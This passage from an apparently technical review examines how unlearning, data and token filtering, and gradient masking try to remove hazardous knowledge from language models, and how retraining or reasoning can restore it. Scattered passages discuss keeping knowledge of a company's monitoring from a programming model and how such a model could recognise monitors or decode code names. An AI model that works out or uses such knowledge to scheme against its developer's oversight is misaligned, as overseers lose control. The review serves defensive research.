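The experiment suggests that distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs, could make unlearning last. The developer first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an existing method, then distills the suppressed model into a fresh network and discards the old weights. If the suppression is good, the outputs used for training reveal little of the hidden knowledge. In tests with Korean, and with multiplication and division, models treated this way relearned the removed ability far more slowly than models that had only gone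 through unlearning, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depends on how good the suppression is, though. In arithmetic, RMU left a poor balance between what the model kept and what it lost, and distilling that model helped less.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

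$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ controls how much of the old weights to give up, and $\beta$ scales the noise. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in RMU's loss.) At $\alpha=0$ the model is unchanged, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is a fresh network. More damage makes relearning slower but repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the computing cost, and it needed labels on only 0.01% of the training data.

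The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild form of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, and tested it against seven kinds of retraining. UNDO slowed the return of WMDP knowledge in every configuration, but the model scored almost 5% lower on general knowledge, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data. A large developer could use far more text. Many developers already distill their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

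### Withholding the knowledge from the start

*Deep Ignorance* is the fullest test of what filtering removes. Its filters start from a blocklist of suspect terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers, the same papers that make up the WMDP forget set. Under the full procedure, a document with at least two of these terms goes to a classifier, a small model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell dangerous biology from harmless text. The procedure used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

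The stricter filter described earlier used only the blocklist. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase that concentrated on high-quality and specialist text. The weaker filter differed only in the final phase, where it also used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged, and so removed 4.96%. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models repeated a little of their remaining text to reach that total.

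Besides general knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues tested physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday inference, and found no loss in any of them. They warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. Whether it harms legitimate biology is a separate question.

The retraining described earlier ran for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens, or two passes through the same 24,453 papers. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added afterwards.

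The retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think suitable text would be harder to obtain, since even WMDP's harmless substitutes for dangerous material were expensive to develop, and the real material would be harder to collect.

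Filtering offers no protection when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge, as the questions with abstracts showed. Adding circuit breaking prevented the filtered models from using the abstracts, so each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. But no combination worked when O'Brien and colleagues first retrained a model on hazardous text and then put the abstract in its prompt.

The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false beliefs. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two corrupted versions of the 24,453 papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes and constant references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these into the final phase of training. The corrupted text seemed to make models slightly slower to relearn the real subject, but it brought no convincing improvement over filtering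 alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

False papers can't have taught the models true virology, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the test questions. They also suspect that rewriting papers one at a time produced errors that didn't form a coherent false picture. Their result is therefore better evidence about careless falsehoods than about implanted beliefs in general. It does show that a model trained on false information may end up more familiar with a subject than a model that was never trained on it.

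Filtering may also work only for specific knowledge. Other researchers filtered toxic text from training data and found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works differently here because toxicity is a tendency that a model can show without any precise knowledge, while virology consists of particular facts found in a small share of documents. If so, a company could filter out information about how its monitoring works but probably couldn't filter out a general willingness to deceive.

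### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard an entire article, even if only one paragraph mentions a dangerous subject. Keeping the article can matter because models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents with only occasional scraps of French, and researchers could still get it to produce basic French.

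Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, which the researchers then either masked or removed. With masking, the tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a blank marker, so the model never receives it. Both methods removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering did, while preserving more of the model's knowledge of biology.

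The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better on larger models. They measured this by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, an unfiltered equivalent would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing power with token removal, compared with about 1/30 with document filtering. The filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, and its answers to ordinary health questions were mostly useless, including one that described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

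Rathi and Radford retrained each model on medical text until it matched an unfiltered one. Larger models needed less retraining relative to the computing power used in their original training, whichever method had removed the knowledge. The decline was steepest for RMU, so the gap between filtering and unlearning widens with size. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took 13 times fewer tokens than undoing token removal, but only 1.5 times fewer than undoing document filtering.

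Filtering may not keep getting more effective as models become more capable. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples supplied by a search tool. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they added errors artificially, even a small increase in a low error rate made the filter much less effective. They could partly compensate by removing more text than necessary, because larger models learned the harmless subjects well enough from what remained. However, removing the extra text hurt general performance.

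Filtered models could still recognise medical text. A simple classifier reading their activations separated medical tokens from others almost as well as it did with unfiltered models, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Training filtered models to refuse medical questions worked as well as training unfiltered ones, or better, at least when the filter removed tokens. Rathi and Radford think the models learn to separate the kinds of text they trained on from the kinds they didn't. A model without medical knowledge can apparently still represent that a question is about an unfamiliar subject.

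### Confining knowledge so that it can be deleted

Knowledge localization lets the model learn the dangerous subject, but in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small group of the network's components for the subject. Documents labeled as covering the subject update only the reserved components. For documents known to be harmless, they switch those components off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Documents of uncertain content update the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

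The advantage over filtering comes from documents that the labels miss, which have their full effect on a model trained with ordinary filtering. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text on the dangerous subject still mainly updated the reserved components, presumably because those components already helped to predict it. They measured how much was learned elsewhere, which they call leakage, by training small models on stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove the Spanish. In one case the model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, and after deletion it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%.

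Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. If the trend continued, localization would address a weakness of filtering at larger scales. They cite evidence from research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training examples, that the number of examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A filter that lets through the same small fraction of a larger dataset would let through more examples, perhaps eventually enough to influence the model.

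They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. The table shows how much retraining each version needed to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

| How the biology was removed | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 350 | 92 million |
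| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Localization did as well as the strictest filter while keeping more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. It slowed general learning by about 6%. One training run also yields two models, because a copy made before the deletion still has the knowledge and could serve vetted users. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share filtering's vulnerability to information supplied in the prompt. Their models were too small to test on WMDP, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

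### What developers do with their own training data

Large companies already filter the data they train models on, but outsiders know little about how well they do it. Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026 that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Shilov and colleagues describe the practice as increasingly common. O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of August 2025, no company had disclosed precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. The "basic" filtering Rathi and Radford describe could therefore be anything from a short list of banned websites to something like the procedure in *Deep Ignorance*.

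Rathi and Radford also suggest that companies with private weights reserve the unrestricted model for trusted users. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing subject back without retraining from scratch, though the expense would still deter most outsiders.

Nearly all of this work concerns misuse, but Rathi and Radford also propose applying their method to text about AI oversight, including honeypots and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, to make a model less able to scheme against its developer. They expect it to work as it did for medicine but haven't tested it. Medicine's recognisable vocabulary makes it fairly easy for a classifier to detect, whereas a company's monitoring practices might come up in ordinary programming discussions without any distinctive terms.

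### When there is nothing to rediscover

Most of the four links in the chain are unnecessary when a model has hidden knowledge, because the truth is already in its weights. Suppose the company in the earlier example uses RMU to make its programming model forget how the monitoring works, then finetunes the model on some of the company's code. That routine training could restore the knowledge without any pull toward accuracy, much as ten harmless examples did in Łucki and colleagues' experiments. The company wouldn't find out if it had tested the model only before the finetuning.

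If filtering kept a model from learning a subject, the model has to get that knowledge from another source. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* give some idea of how much text it takes to put specialist knowledge into the weights. But a system can often manage with much less, because a task may depend on a single fact that one document in its prompt can supply.

The difference also matters for testing whether a system can rediscover removed knowledge. If an unlearned model starts answering virology questions after some reasoning or unrelated training, it may have worked out the answers or regained access to what it already knew. Such a test therefore has to start with a model that never learned the subject, which usually means training one from scratch. That is expensive, and the filtered models in these studies have at most 6.9 billion parameters, so the cleanest tests exist only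 for models much less capable than the ones the argument is about.

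## Why hazardous knowledge is hard to separate from general competence

To remove a subject from a model, a developer has to decide where the subject ends. Virology overlaps with immunology, vaccine design and cell biology, and a model needs some of the same knowledge for all of them. Entanglement is the overlap between hazardous knowledge and the knowledge or skill that legitimate work requires. Where the overlap is large, removing enough to keep the model from inferring what was removed may also make it worse at legitimate work.

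### Shared facts, principles and skills

Sometimes the same fact has both legitimate and harmful uses. A doctor has to know a drug's toxic dose to avoid it, and a poisoner can use the same number. If a developer removes that number from a model to stop the poisoner, the doctor can't get it from the model either.

In other cases, hazardous knowledge can be derived from a general theory that also has harmless uses. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of nuclear engineering, where simulations of how neutrons move through matter are used for civilian reactors and for producing medical isotopes, but rest on the same physics as weapons. If a developer deleted every document about weapons, the remaining documents would still contain that physics. How much a model could work out about weapons from the physics alone depends on how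 well it reasons and how much of the missing knowledge comes from experiments rather than theory.

Harmful and legitimate work can also depend on the same skill. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. The same paper pairs checking that a security patch works with automated attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Skills are harder to remove than facts because a developer can't break a skill down into statements to list and delete.

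Most real work combines specific facts, general knowledge and skill. Designing a vaccine, for example, takes facts about one virus, general immunology and some skill in interpreting results. Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning dual-use information could therefore seriously harm its beneficial uses.

### The forget-closure

Even a single fact is rarely isolated from other knowledge. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) uses the term "forget-closure" for a target fact together with everything from which it could be reconstructed. This includes paraphrases, intermediate results that imply the fact, and longer chains of reasoning that lead to it.

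Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with an invented family. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget T, that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows A, that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, and B, that Camila's husband is Xavier. It may know both of these from Xavier's side as well, as A′ (Xavier's child is Wyatt) and B′ (Xavier's wife is Camila). With arrows from facts to what they imply, the graph is:

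$$\left.\begin{array}{l}A'\leftrightarrow A\\[3pt] B'\leftrightarrow B\end{array}\right\}\;\rightarrow\;T$$

| Facts removed | Facts left | Does T still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| T | A, A′, B, B′ | Yes, from A and B |
| T, A | A′, B, B′ | Yes, because A′ implies A |
| T, A, A′ | B, B′ | No |
| T, B, B′ | A, A′ | No |

The forget-closure of T contains all five facts, but removing three is enough. The model can keep the fact about the marriage or the fact about the fatherhood, but not both.

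Wu and colleagues call the removal of a fact "deep unlearning" when nobody could deduce the fact from what is left. Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knows, $U$ the facts removed, and $R$ the rules that connect them. If $\Omega(K\setminus U,R)$ stands for everything the rules yield from the remaining facts, then deep unlearning of a fact $k$ requires

$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,R).$$

A removed set is minimal if putting back any one of its facts would make $k$ deducible again. The same fact can have several minimal sets, as in the last two rows of the table.

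The rules treat every inference as certain, but real inferences often aren't. For example, a woman's husband may not be the father of her child. The remaining facts may therefore only make the target likely, but a likely answer can be good enough for someone who wants to use it.

### How much else has to go

Wu and colleagues measured how much other knowledge models lose when they unlearn a fact. They taught 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They then tried four unlearning methods on 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. Some relationships could be inferred from others using 48 rules, so making a model unable to infer just one could require removing more than ten facts.

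Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the target badly, removed the target alone with little other harm. But no method could remove 80% of a minimal set while keeping 80% of the model's other facts. The best average result was a loss of 23% of those other facts, or about 160, to remove one target. Even then, part of the minimal set remained, so the target could still be deduced unless the accidental losses happened to block the remaining path.

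The losses fell mostly on related facts. After gradient ascent, the two larger models retained over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. A family tree is an extreme case, though, since almost every relationship in it follows from several others. An isolated technical fact probably has a much smaller forget-closure.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on 200 real facts from a database built largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they collected the related facts that the model still held with some confidence and had a stronger model judge how well these supported the unlearned fact. Counting the related facts lowered the measured effect of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases, and by more than 30% in over half. For instance, one model seemed to have forgotten that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield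 Place in Toronto. But it still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner, so the judge could connect the firm to the building.

The judge was a different model, so the test shows that the remaining facts supported the answer, but not that the unlearned model would have combined them. Wei and colleagues also found a tradeoff between precision and thoroughness. When unlearning left more than 80% of the neighbouring facts intact, most of the facts supporting the target survived too. Models also lost more neighbouring knowledge when there were more targets to unlearn.

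A developer can reduce the damage by choosing carefully which paths to break. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, did this for 100 facts about Harry Potter characters, using two recent models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. They searched each model for paths, or chains of facts, that supported a target fact. They then calculated a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path they found. The table gives their results with gradient ascent. The path score is 1 if unlearning broke every supporting path and 0 if it weakened none. The other columns show how often the model's answers stayed the same on nearby facts that didn't support the target.

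| What the training tried to remove | Number of facts | Path score, Qwen3.5-27B | Nearby answers unchanged | Path score, Gemma4-31B | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.80 | 89% | 0.55 | 89% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 232–236 | 0.93 | 75% | 0.69 | 91% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 616–639 | 0.96 | 71% | 1.00 | 0% |

The minimum cut added fewer than 1.4 facts per target, while including all the supporting facts added more than five. Unlearning all of them severely damaged the Gemma model, whose score on a reasoning test also fell to zero. This was partly due to the method, because a gentler one, SimNPO, left 79% of nearby answers unchanged on the same model and still reached a path score of 0.81. On Qwen, scores on a broad test of general knowledge barely changed in any of these conditions, so they would not have revealed the loss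 of a quarter of the nearby answers.

Developers can cut only the paths they have found. Wang and colleagues first asked the models for related facts, then used the models' internal activity to decode names that never appeared in the answers. The second step raised the number of valid supporting paths found in Gemma from 828 to 1,376, but a search of a graph built from the books found 2,794. The method also got weaker as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average path score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, which is far fewer than the number of facts in a subject like virology. The score may have fallen because the search covered the additional targets less well.

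Whether a fact seems to be gone can also depend on how the question is asked. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three models with direct questions and six kinds of indirect ones. For example, if a model has been trained to forget that a man was a French citizen, one indirect question might be on which continent he held citizenship. With one method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning cut accuracy by 64% on questions that required a simple chain of facts like this, but by only 28% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

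Unlearning sometimes lowered accuracy more on indirect questions than on direct ones. On the same model, RMU cut accuracy by 22% on direct questions and by 88% on questions that combined several conditions. It may have damaged the model's ability to combine conditions as well as its knowledge. The results are a good reason not to rely on a single form of question when testing unlearning, but they don't show that every kind of indirect question can still draw out the knowledge.

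### What nearby fields lose

Tests of unlearning usually cover the hazardous subject and general knowledge but not the topics in between. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested those topics for biology in *RippleBench*. They started from 584 topics in the WMDP questions, used Wikipedia to find articles at increasing distances from each topic, and generated about 353,000 questions from the articles. They then tested eight unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

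All eight unlearning methods reduced accuracy most on questions close to the hazardous topics, and for nearly all of them the loss shrank as the questions became less related. Earlier reports on the same models had found only minimal damage because they relied on a broad test of general knowledge. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the questions moved away from the target, while gradient difference and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. The pattern for each method was nearly the same on three other models.

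That consistency suggests some of the damage comes from the method rather than the subject. Rinberg and colleagues make a similar distinction. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that kept the harmless pieces could rebuild the hazardous knowledge from them. But unlearning can also suppress two topics together merely because they often appear in the same texts, and a better method could avoid that.

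The eight models also lost much more accuracy on the original WMDP questions than on Wikipedia questions about the same topics. The Wikipedia questions may be easier, but the methods seem to have partly suppressed particular wordings. If so, a model could get worse at neighbouring biology and still retain a fair amount of knowledge about the topic its developer wanted to remove.

How a model stores knowledge may also matter. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models trained so that the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep shared more or less of the network's internal structure. With the same data and unlearning algorithm, more sharing made the side effects worse, although the changes in training may also have altered other properties of the models. It is harder to predict which facts will leak. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*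 (2025) measured how strongly facts were connected to others, and found that the relation between these connections and the model's behaviour weakened under one unlearning method and reversed under another.

### Biological models trained without viruses

Models of biological sequences offer a cleaner test of filtering, since a database already labels which sequences come from viruses. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. The narrowest filter they used removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and any close relatives in other organisms.

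Filtering out viruses changed the models' loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008, but raised their loss on viral proteins by about 0.4 at 650 million parameters. The widest filter harmed performance on non-viral proteins no more than narrower ones did. In the unlearning results, by contrast, removing more facts damaged more of the surrounding knowledge. This difference suggests that a wide filter can do little damage to other knowledge if the subject has a natural boundary.

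But plenty of legitimate work lies inside that boundary. Predicting how a mutation will affect a viral protein could help someone design a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous, and the filtered models became less useful for either purpose. They also became worse at filling in sequences, mostly for human-infecting viruses that are *not* on the list of pathogens of concern. These were chiefly retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best. For the family that includes influenza, removing every viral protein from the training data hardly changed the 3-billion-parameter model's predictions about mutations.

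Filtered models also learned some things about viruses from general principles. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without any viral proteins improved about 36% as much, though the margin of error was wide (13% to 60%). They must have learned this from other organisms, possibly in part from proteins closely related to viral ones, which this filter left in. At the larger sizes, filtering hurt predictions of a viral protein's fitness more than predictions of its stability, which makes sense if stability depends more on physics that all proteins share.

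Developers of biological models already use this kind of exclusion. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins and reported that the model did substantially worse on viral mutations but only slightly worse elsewhere. In 2025, Black and colleagues finetuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes it had never seen and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Their test shows that outsiders can add abilities to the model, but not how much of the lost ability they restored, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion.

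Maiwald and colleagues could answer that question for their own models because they had trained unfiltered versions for comparison. Finetuning on the excluded viral proteins brought the filtered models back to the unfiltered level, and even for the largest model this cost at most about $80 in computing time. The filtering therefore would not stop someone who had the viral sequences and wanted to undo it. Restoring the viral knowledge slightly worsened performance on other proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

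### How separable each domain is

Much hazardous knowledge is specific, and most people never need it for their work. Filtering out dangerous biology did not measurably reduce the general ability of O'Brien and colleagues' models, and the protein models show that a subject can be removed even with a very wide filter. General theory also can't supply every detail. The effect of a particular change to a virus is learned from experiments, and a model that knows only cell biology would have to guess it or measure it. A developer doesn't need to remove all the knowledge a dangerous project requires. If the project needs ten pieces of knowledge and one is hard to replace, removing that one may be enough, and the developer can leave the other nine in as part of ordinary biology.

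This argument is strongest for the details of particular pathogens. Its weakness is that the losses fall on a small group of people, such as vaccine researchers, and hardly show up in a general test. Those losses may be acceptable, especially if vetted researchers can use an unrestricted model, as Li and colleagues proposed, but a developer who checks only general knowledge won't know how large they are.

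The case for separating hazardous knowledge from general competence is weakest in cybersecurity. In its summary of *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety presented unlearning as a success but conceded that defenders use knowledge of attackers' tactics to find and remove vulnerabilities. Some of that knowledge is specific facts, such as how a known attack tool works, which a developer could filter out. But finding a new flaw means working out what a program will do with input its author didn't expect, and programmers do the same when they debug. A model could learn this skill from ordinary code and bug reports without reading about hacking.

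Removing the skill itself would probably require making the model worse at understanding code. That would also make it a poor defender, since checking a security patch means testing whether the attack still succeeds. Defenders and attackers differ mostly in whose system they are working on and what they intend to do there, and a model's weights contain neither. Developers can at least account for these differences by controlling who may use the model or which requests it refuses. Rathi and Radford concede that classifier-based filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the developer's real concern is how the model behaves, but they still consider it safer than relying on safeguards added after training.

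Chemistry and nuclear engineering seem to lie between these cases. General theory covers much of the hazardous subject in both fields, but a working result also depends on specific measurements and practical details that most chemists and reactor engineers never need. The experiments on deep unlearning and viral proteins don't cover either field, so this is a guess based on the kind of knowledge involved.

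A company that wants to hide its monitoring from a programming model could filter out the details with little loss of programming ability, since most programming tasks don't require them. But the model may have to work on the company's logging software, and a model that reads code well can recognise a monitor there.

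## Whether removed knowledge can be rederived from what remains

Rederiving removed knowledge means reaching it by reasoning from what remains, without being given it again. This is harder than reading the answer, as a model does when it recognises a monitor in its company's logging code. Whether a system can rederive something depends partly on how well it reasons and partly on the knowledge itself, because no amount of reasoning will reach some facts.

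### What reasoning can supply

If a developer deletes every statement of Pythagoras's theorem from a model but leaves the axioms of geometry, the model still has all the information it needs to prove the theorem. Getting it back takes only computation. A secret key made by tossing a coin 40 times is at the other extreme. There are $2^{40}$ equally likely keys, so someone who can check one key at a time needs on average

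$$\frac{2^{40}+1}{2}\approx 2^{39}\approx 550\text{ billion}$$

guesses. A cleverer guesser does no better, because nothing else in the world bears on how the coin fell.

Information theory gives the general rule. Let $K$ stand for the removed knowledge and $R$ for everything the system still has. Whatever the system concludes by reasoning alone is some function $f(R)$, and

$$I(K;f(R))\le I(K;R),$$

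where $I$ is mutual information, the measure Deeb and Roger used to define erasure. Reasoning can make the information in $R$ usable, but it can't add to it. For the key, the right-hand side is zero and stays zero.

Deeb and Roger's kind of erasure applies only to contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been different, such as the year the World Health Organization started. It doesn't really fit a theorem like Pythagoras's, which could not have been false.

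A system can also have enough information to determine an answer without being able to work it out. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but finding them can take an ordinary computer impractically long. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes a similar limit in science, which he calls computational irreducibility. Even when scientists know the rules a system follows, they may have no faster way to predict its behavior than to apply the rules step by step. The laws of physics presumably determine what a given mutation does to an organism, but nobody can simulate a whole organism atom by atom, so biologists run the experiment. A system with limited computing power may therefore do no better than chance at predicting many results that are derivable in principle.

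### Where scientific knowledge falls

Most scientific knowledge is harder to rederive than a theorem but easier than a cryptographic key. A theory summarises many observations, so a model that keeps the observations may be able to infer the theory, although several theories may fit equally well. A measured constant usually can't be derived from theory, but a model may be able to calculate it from other values. For example, no accepted theory predicts the size of the electron's charge, but it equals the Faraday constant divided by the Avogadro constant, and chemistry textbooks give both. If nobody has repeated an experiment, its result may appear in just one paper, and without that paper a model can only make an educated guess.

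An educated guess can be quite good, though. Suppose a model has lost the temperature at which some enzyme works best. Its general knowledge of biochemistry might still narrow the answer to between 20 and 80 degrees, and testing every five degrees takes 13 runs. So little information is missing that a system with access to a laboratory could replace it in an afternoon.

It is much harder to recover many such details at once. A procedure that involves ten choices with ten options each has ten billion possible combinations, which amounts to about 33 bits of missing information. If a test reveals only whether the whole procedure worked, finding the right combination takes about five billion attempts on average. If each choice can be tested separately, 100 tests are enough, because each test reveals more of the same missing information. A developer who wants removed knowledge to stay removed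 should therefore consider what experiments a system can run as well as what it can work out.

Some laboratory know-how is never written down, such as how a healthy cell culture looks to someone who has tended hundreds of them. Filtering text doesn't remove this knowledge because the text never contained it. It may still be the hardest part for a language model to rederive, since the model has neither the facts nor the experience from which people learn them.

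### Inference during training

A language model can also draw inferences while it trains, without writing down any reasoning. It can combine evidence spread over many training documents, none of which is in its prompt when it answers. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by finetuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks. In the best-known task, the training examples gave only distances and compass directions between known cities and a place labelled, for example, "City 50337". The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The model could name one of the hidden cities, Paris, without working through the distances in writing.

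| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | GPT-3.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between a hidden city and distant known cities | Which city it was | Correct 56% of the time, averaged over five cities |
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but its probabilities distinguished a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 finetuned models |
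| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | Correct for most simple functions, weak on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from either of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct value, compared with 50% for guessing |

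The coin result shows that a model can combine evidence from many training examples. Each example was a single flip, and telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Combining separate conclusions was harder. GPT-3.5 did only 6% better than the baseline when it had to apply one inferred function to the output of another, even though the researchers had trained it on examples of such combinations for other functions.

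GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, without letting it reason in writing, than when they finetuned it. It essentially failed on three of the five tasks with the examples in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably drew the inference during finetuning rather than recalling the examples and working out the answer when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

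The task in these experiments was much easier than rederiving removed knowledge. The model already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. It also saw about 5,000 examples for each city, while a person with a globe could usually find the place from three exact distances. (The researchers added noise to the distances and didn't look for the smallest number of examples that would work.) Real training data would contain far fewer clues among far more irrelevant text. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought models at the time were unlikely to piece together such clues in situations that matter for safety.

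Still, the Locations result suggests that using code names may not keep a model ignorant. If a company replaced the name of its monitoring product with a code name throughout its documents, a model trained on those documents might work out which product it was.

A later study, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025), found similarly mixed results. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots talking. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked for its name. Only GPT-4o succeeded, and only with Pangolin. After a series of replies in Axolotl's style, it became less likely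 to call itself Axolotl. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at connecting it to a name.

A programming model would need the same ability to connect a few rejected pieces of code with a monitoring policy it once read about. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier and had no chance to reason at length in writing about the evidence, so the results are weak evidence of what a 2026 system could work out with hours to think.

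### Models trained only on old text

Models trained on historical text come closest to a direct test of rederivation. A model that has read nothing written after 1900 can't have read about quantum mechanics, and researchers know that people later discovered it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these "vintage" language models. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) call this the Einstein test.

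General relativity is a favourable example because Einstein needed few observations that weren't available in 1911. Many other discoveries depended on new instruments and experiments. A vintage model that failed to predict one of these discoveries might have reasoned well from too little evidence.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has about 3.3 billion parameters and trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. It is far from passing the Einstein test. Luo and colleagues found that it scored 23.9% on a harder set of school science questions, about what guessing would give, and 36.7% on an easier set. A version trained for question answering correctly explained and dated only 5.6% of the historical events they tested it on, all from before its cutoff.

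A weak model can still produce a sentence that resembles modern physics, so the design of a rediscovery test matters a lot. GPT-1900 learned to answer questions by training on replies that a modern language model had written freely. Luo and colleagues warn that such replies can carry modern ideas and language into a historical model even if they state no modern facts. An apparent insight from GPT-1900 could therefore come from the replies it was trained on.

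The prompt can also give away much of the answer. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a researcher picks the five experimental results that led to a discovery from 10,000 known at the time, and asks the model to explain them. There are about $8\times10^{17}$ ways to choose five results, so the choice supplies nearly 60 bits of information, more than the secret key contained. Deciding which results matter was part of the original discovery, and the researcher has already done it for the model.

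Lenient scoring can have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues scored answers about historical events by a strict standard, which required the correct year and some correct information not given in the question, and by a relaxed standard, which required only the information. One version of their model, TypewriterLM, scored 3.6% by the strict standard and 20.5% by the relaxed one. A judge could be even more generous with vague answers about physics, especially if the judge knows what the model was supposed to discover.

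### Talkie and the problem of leaks

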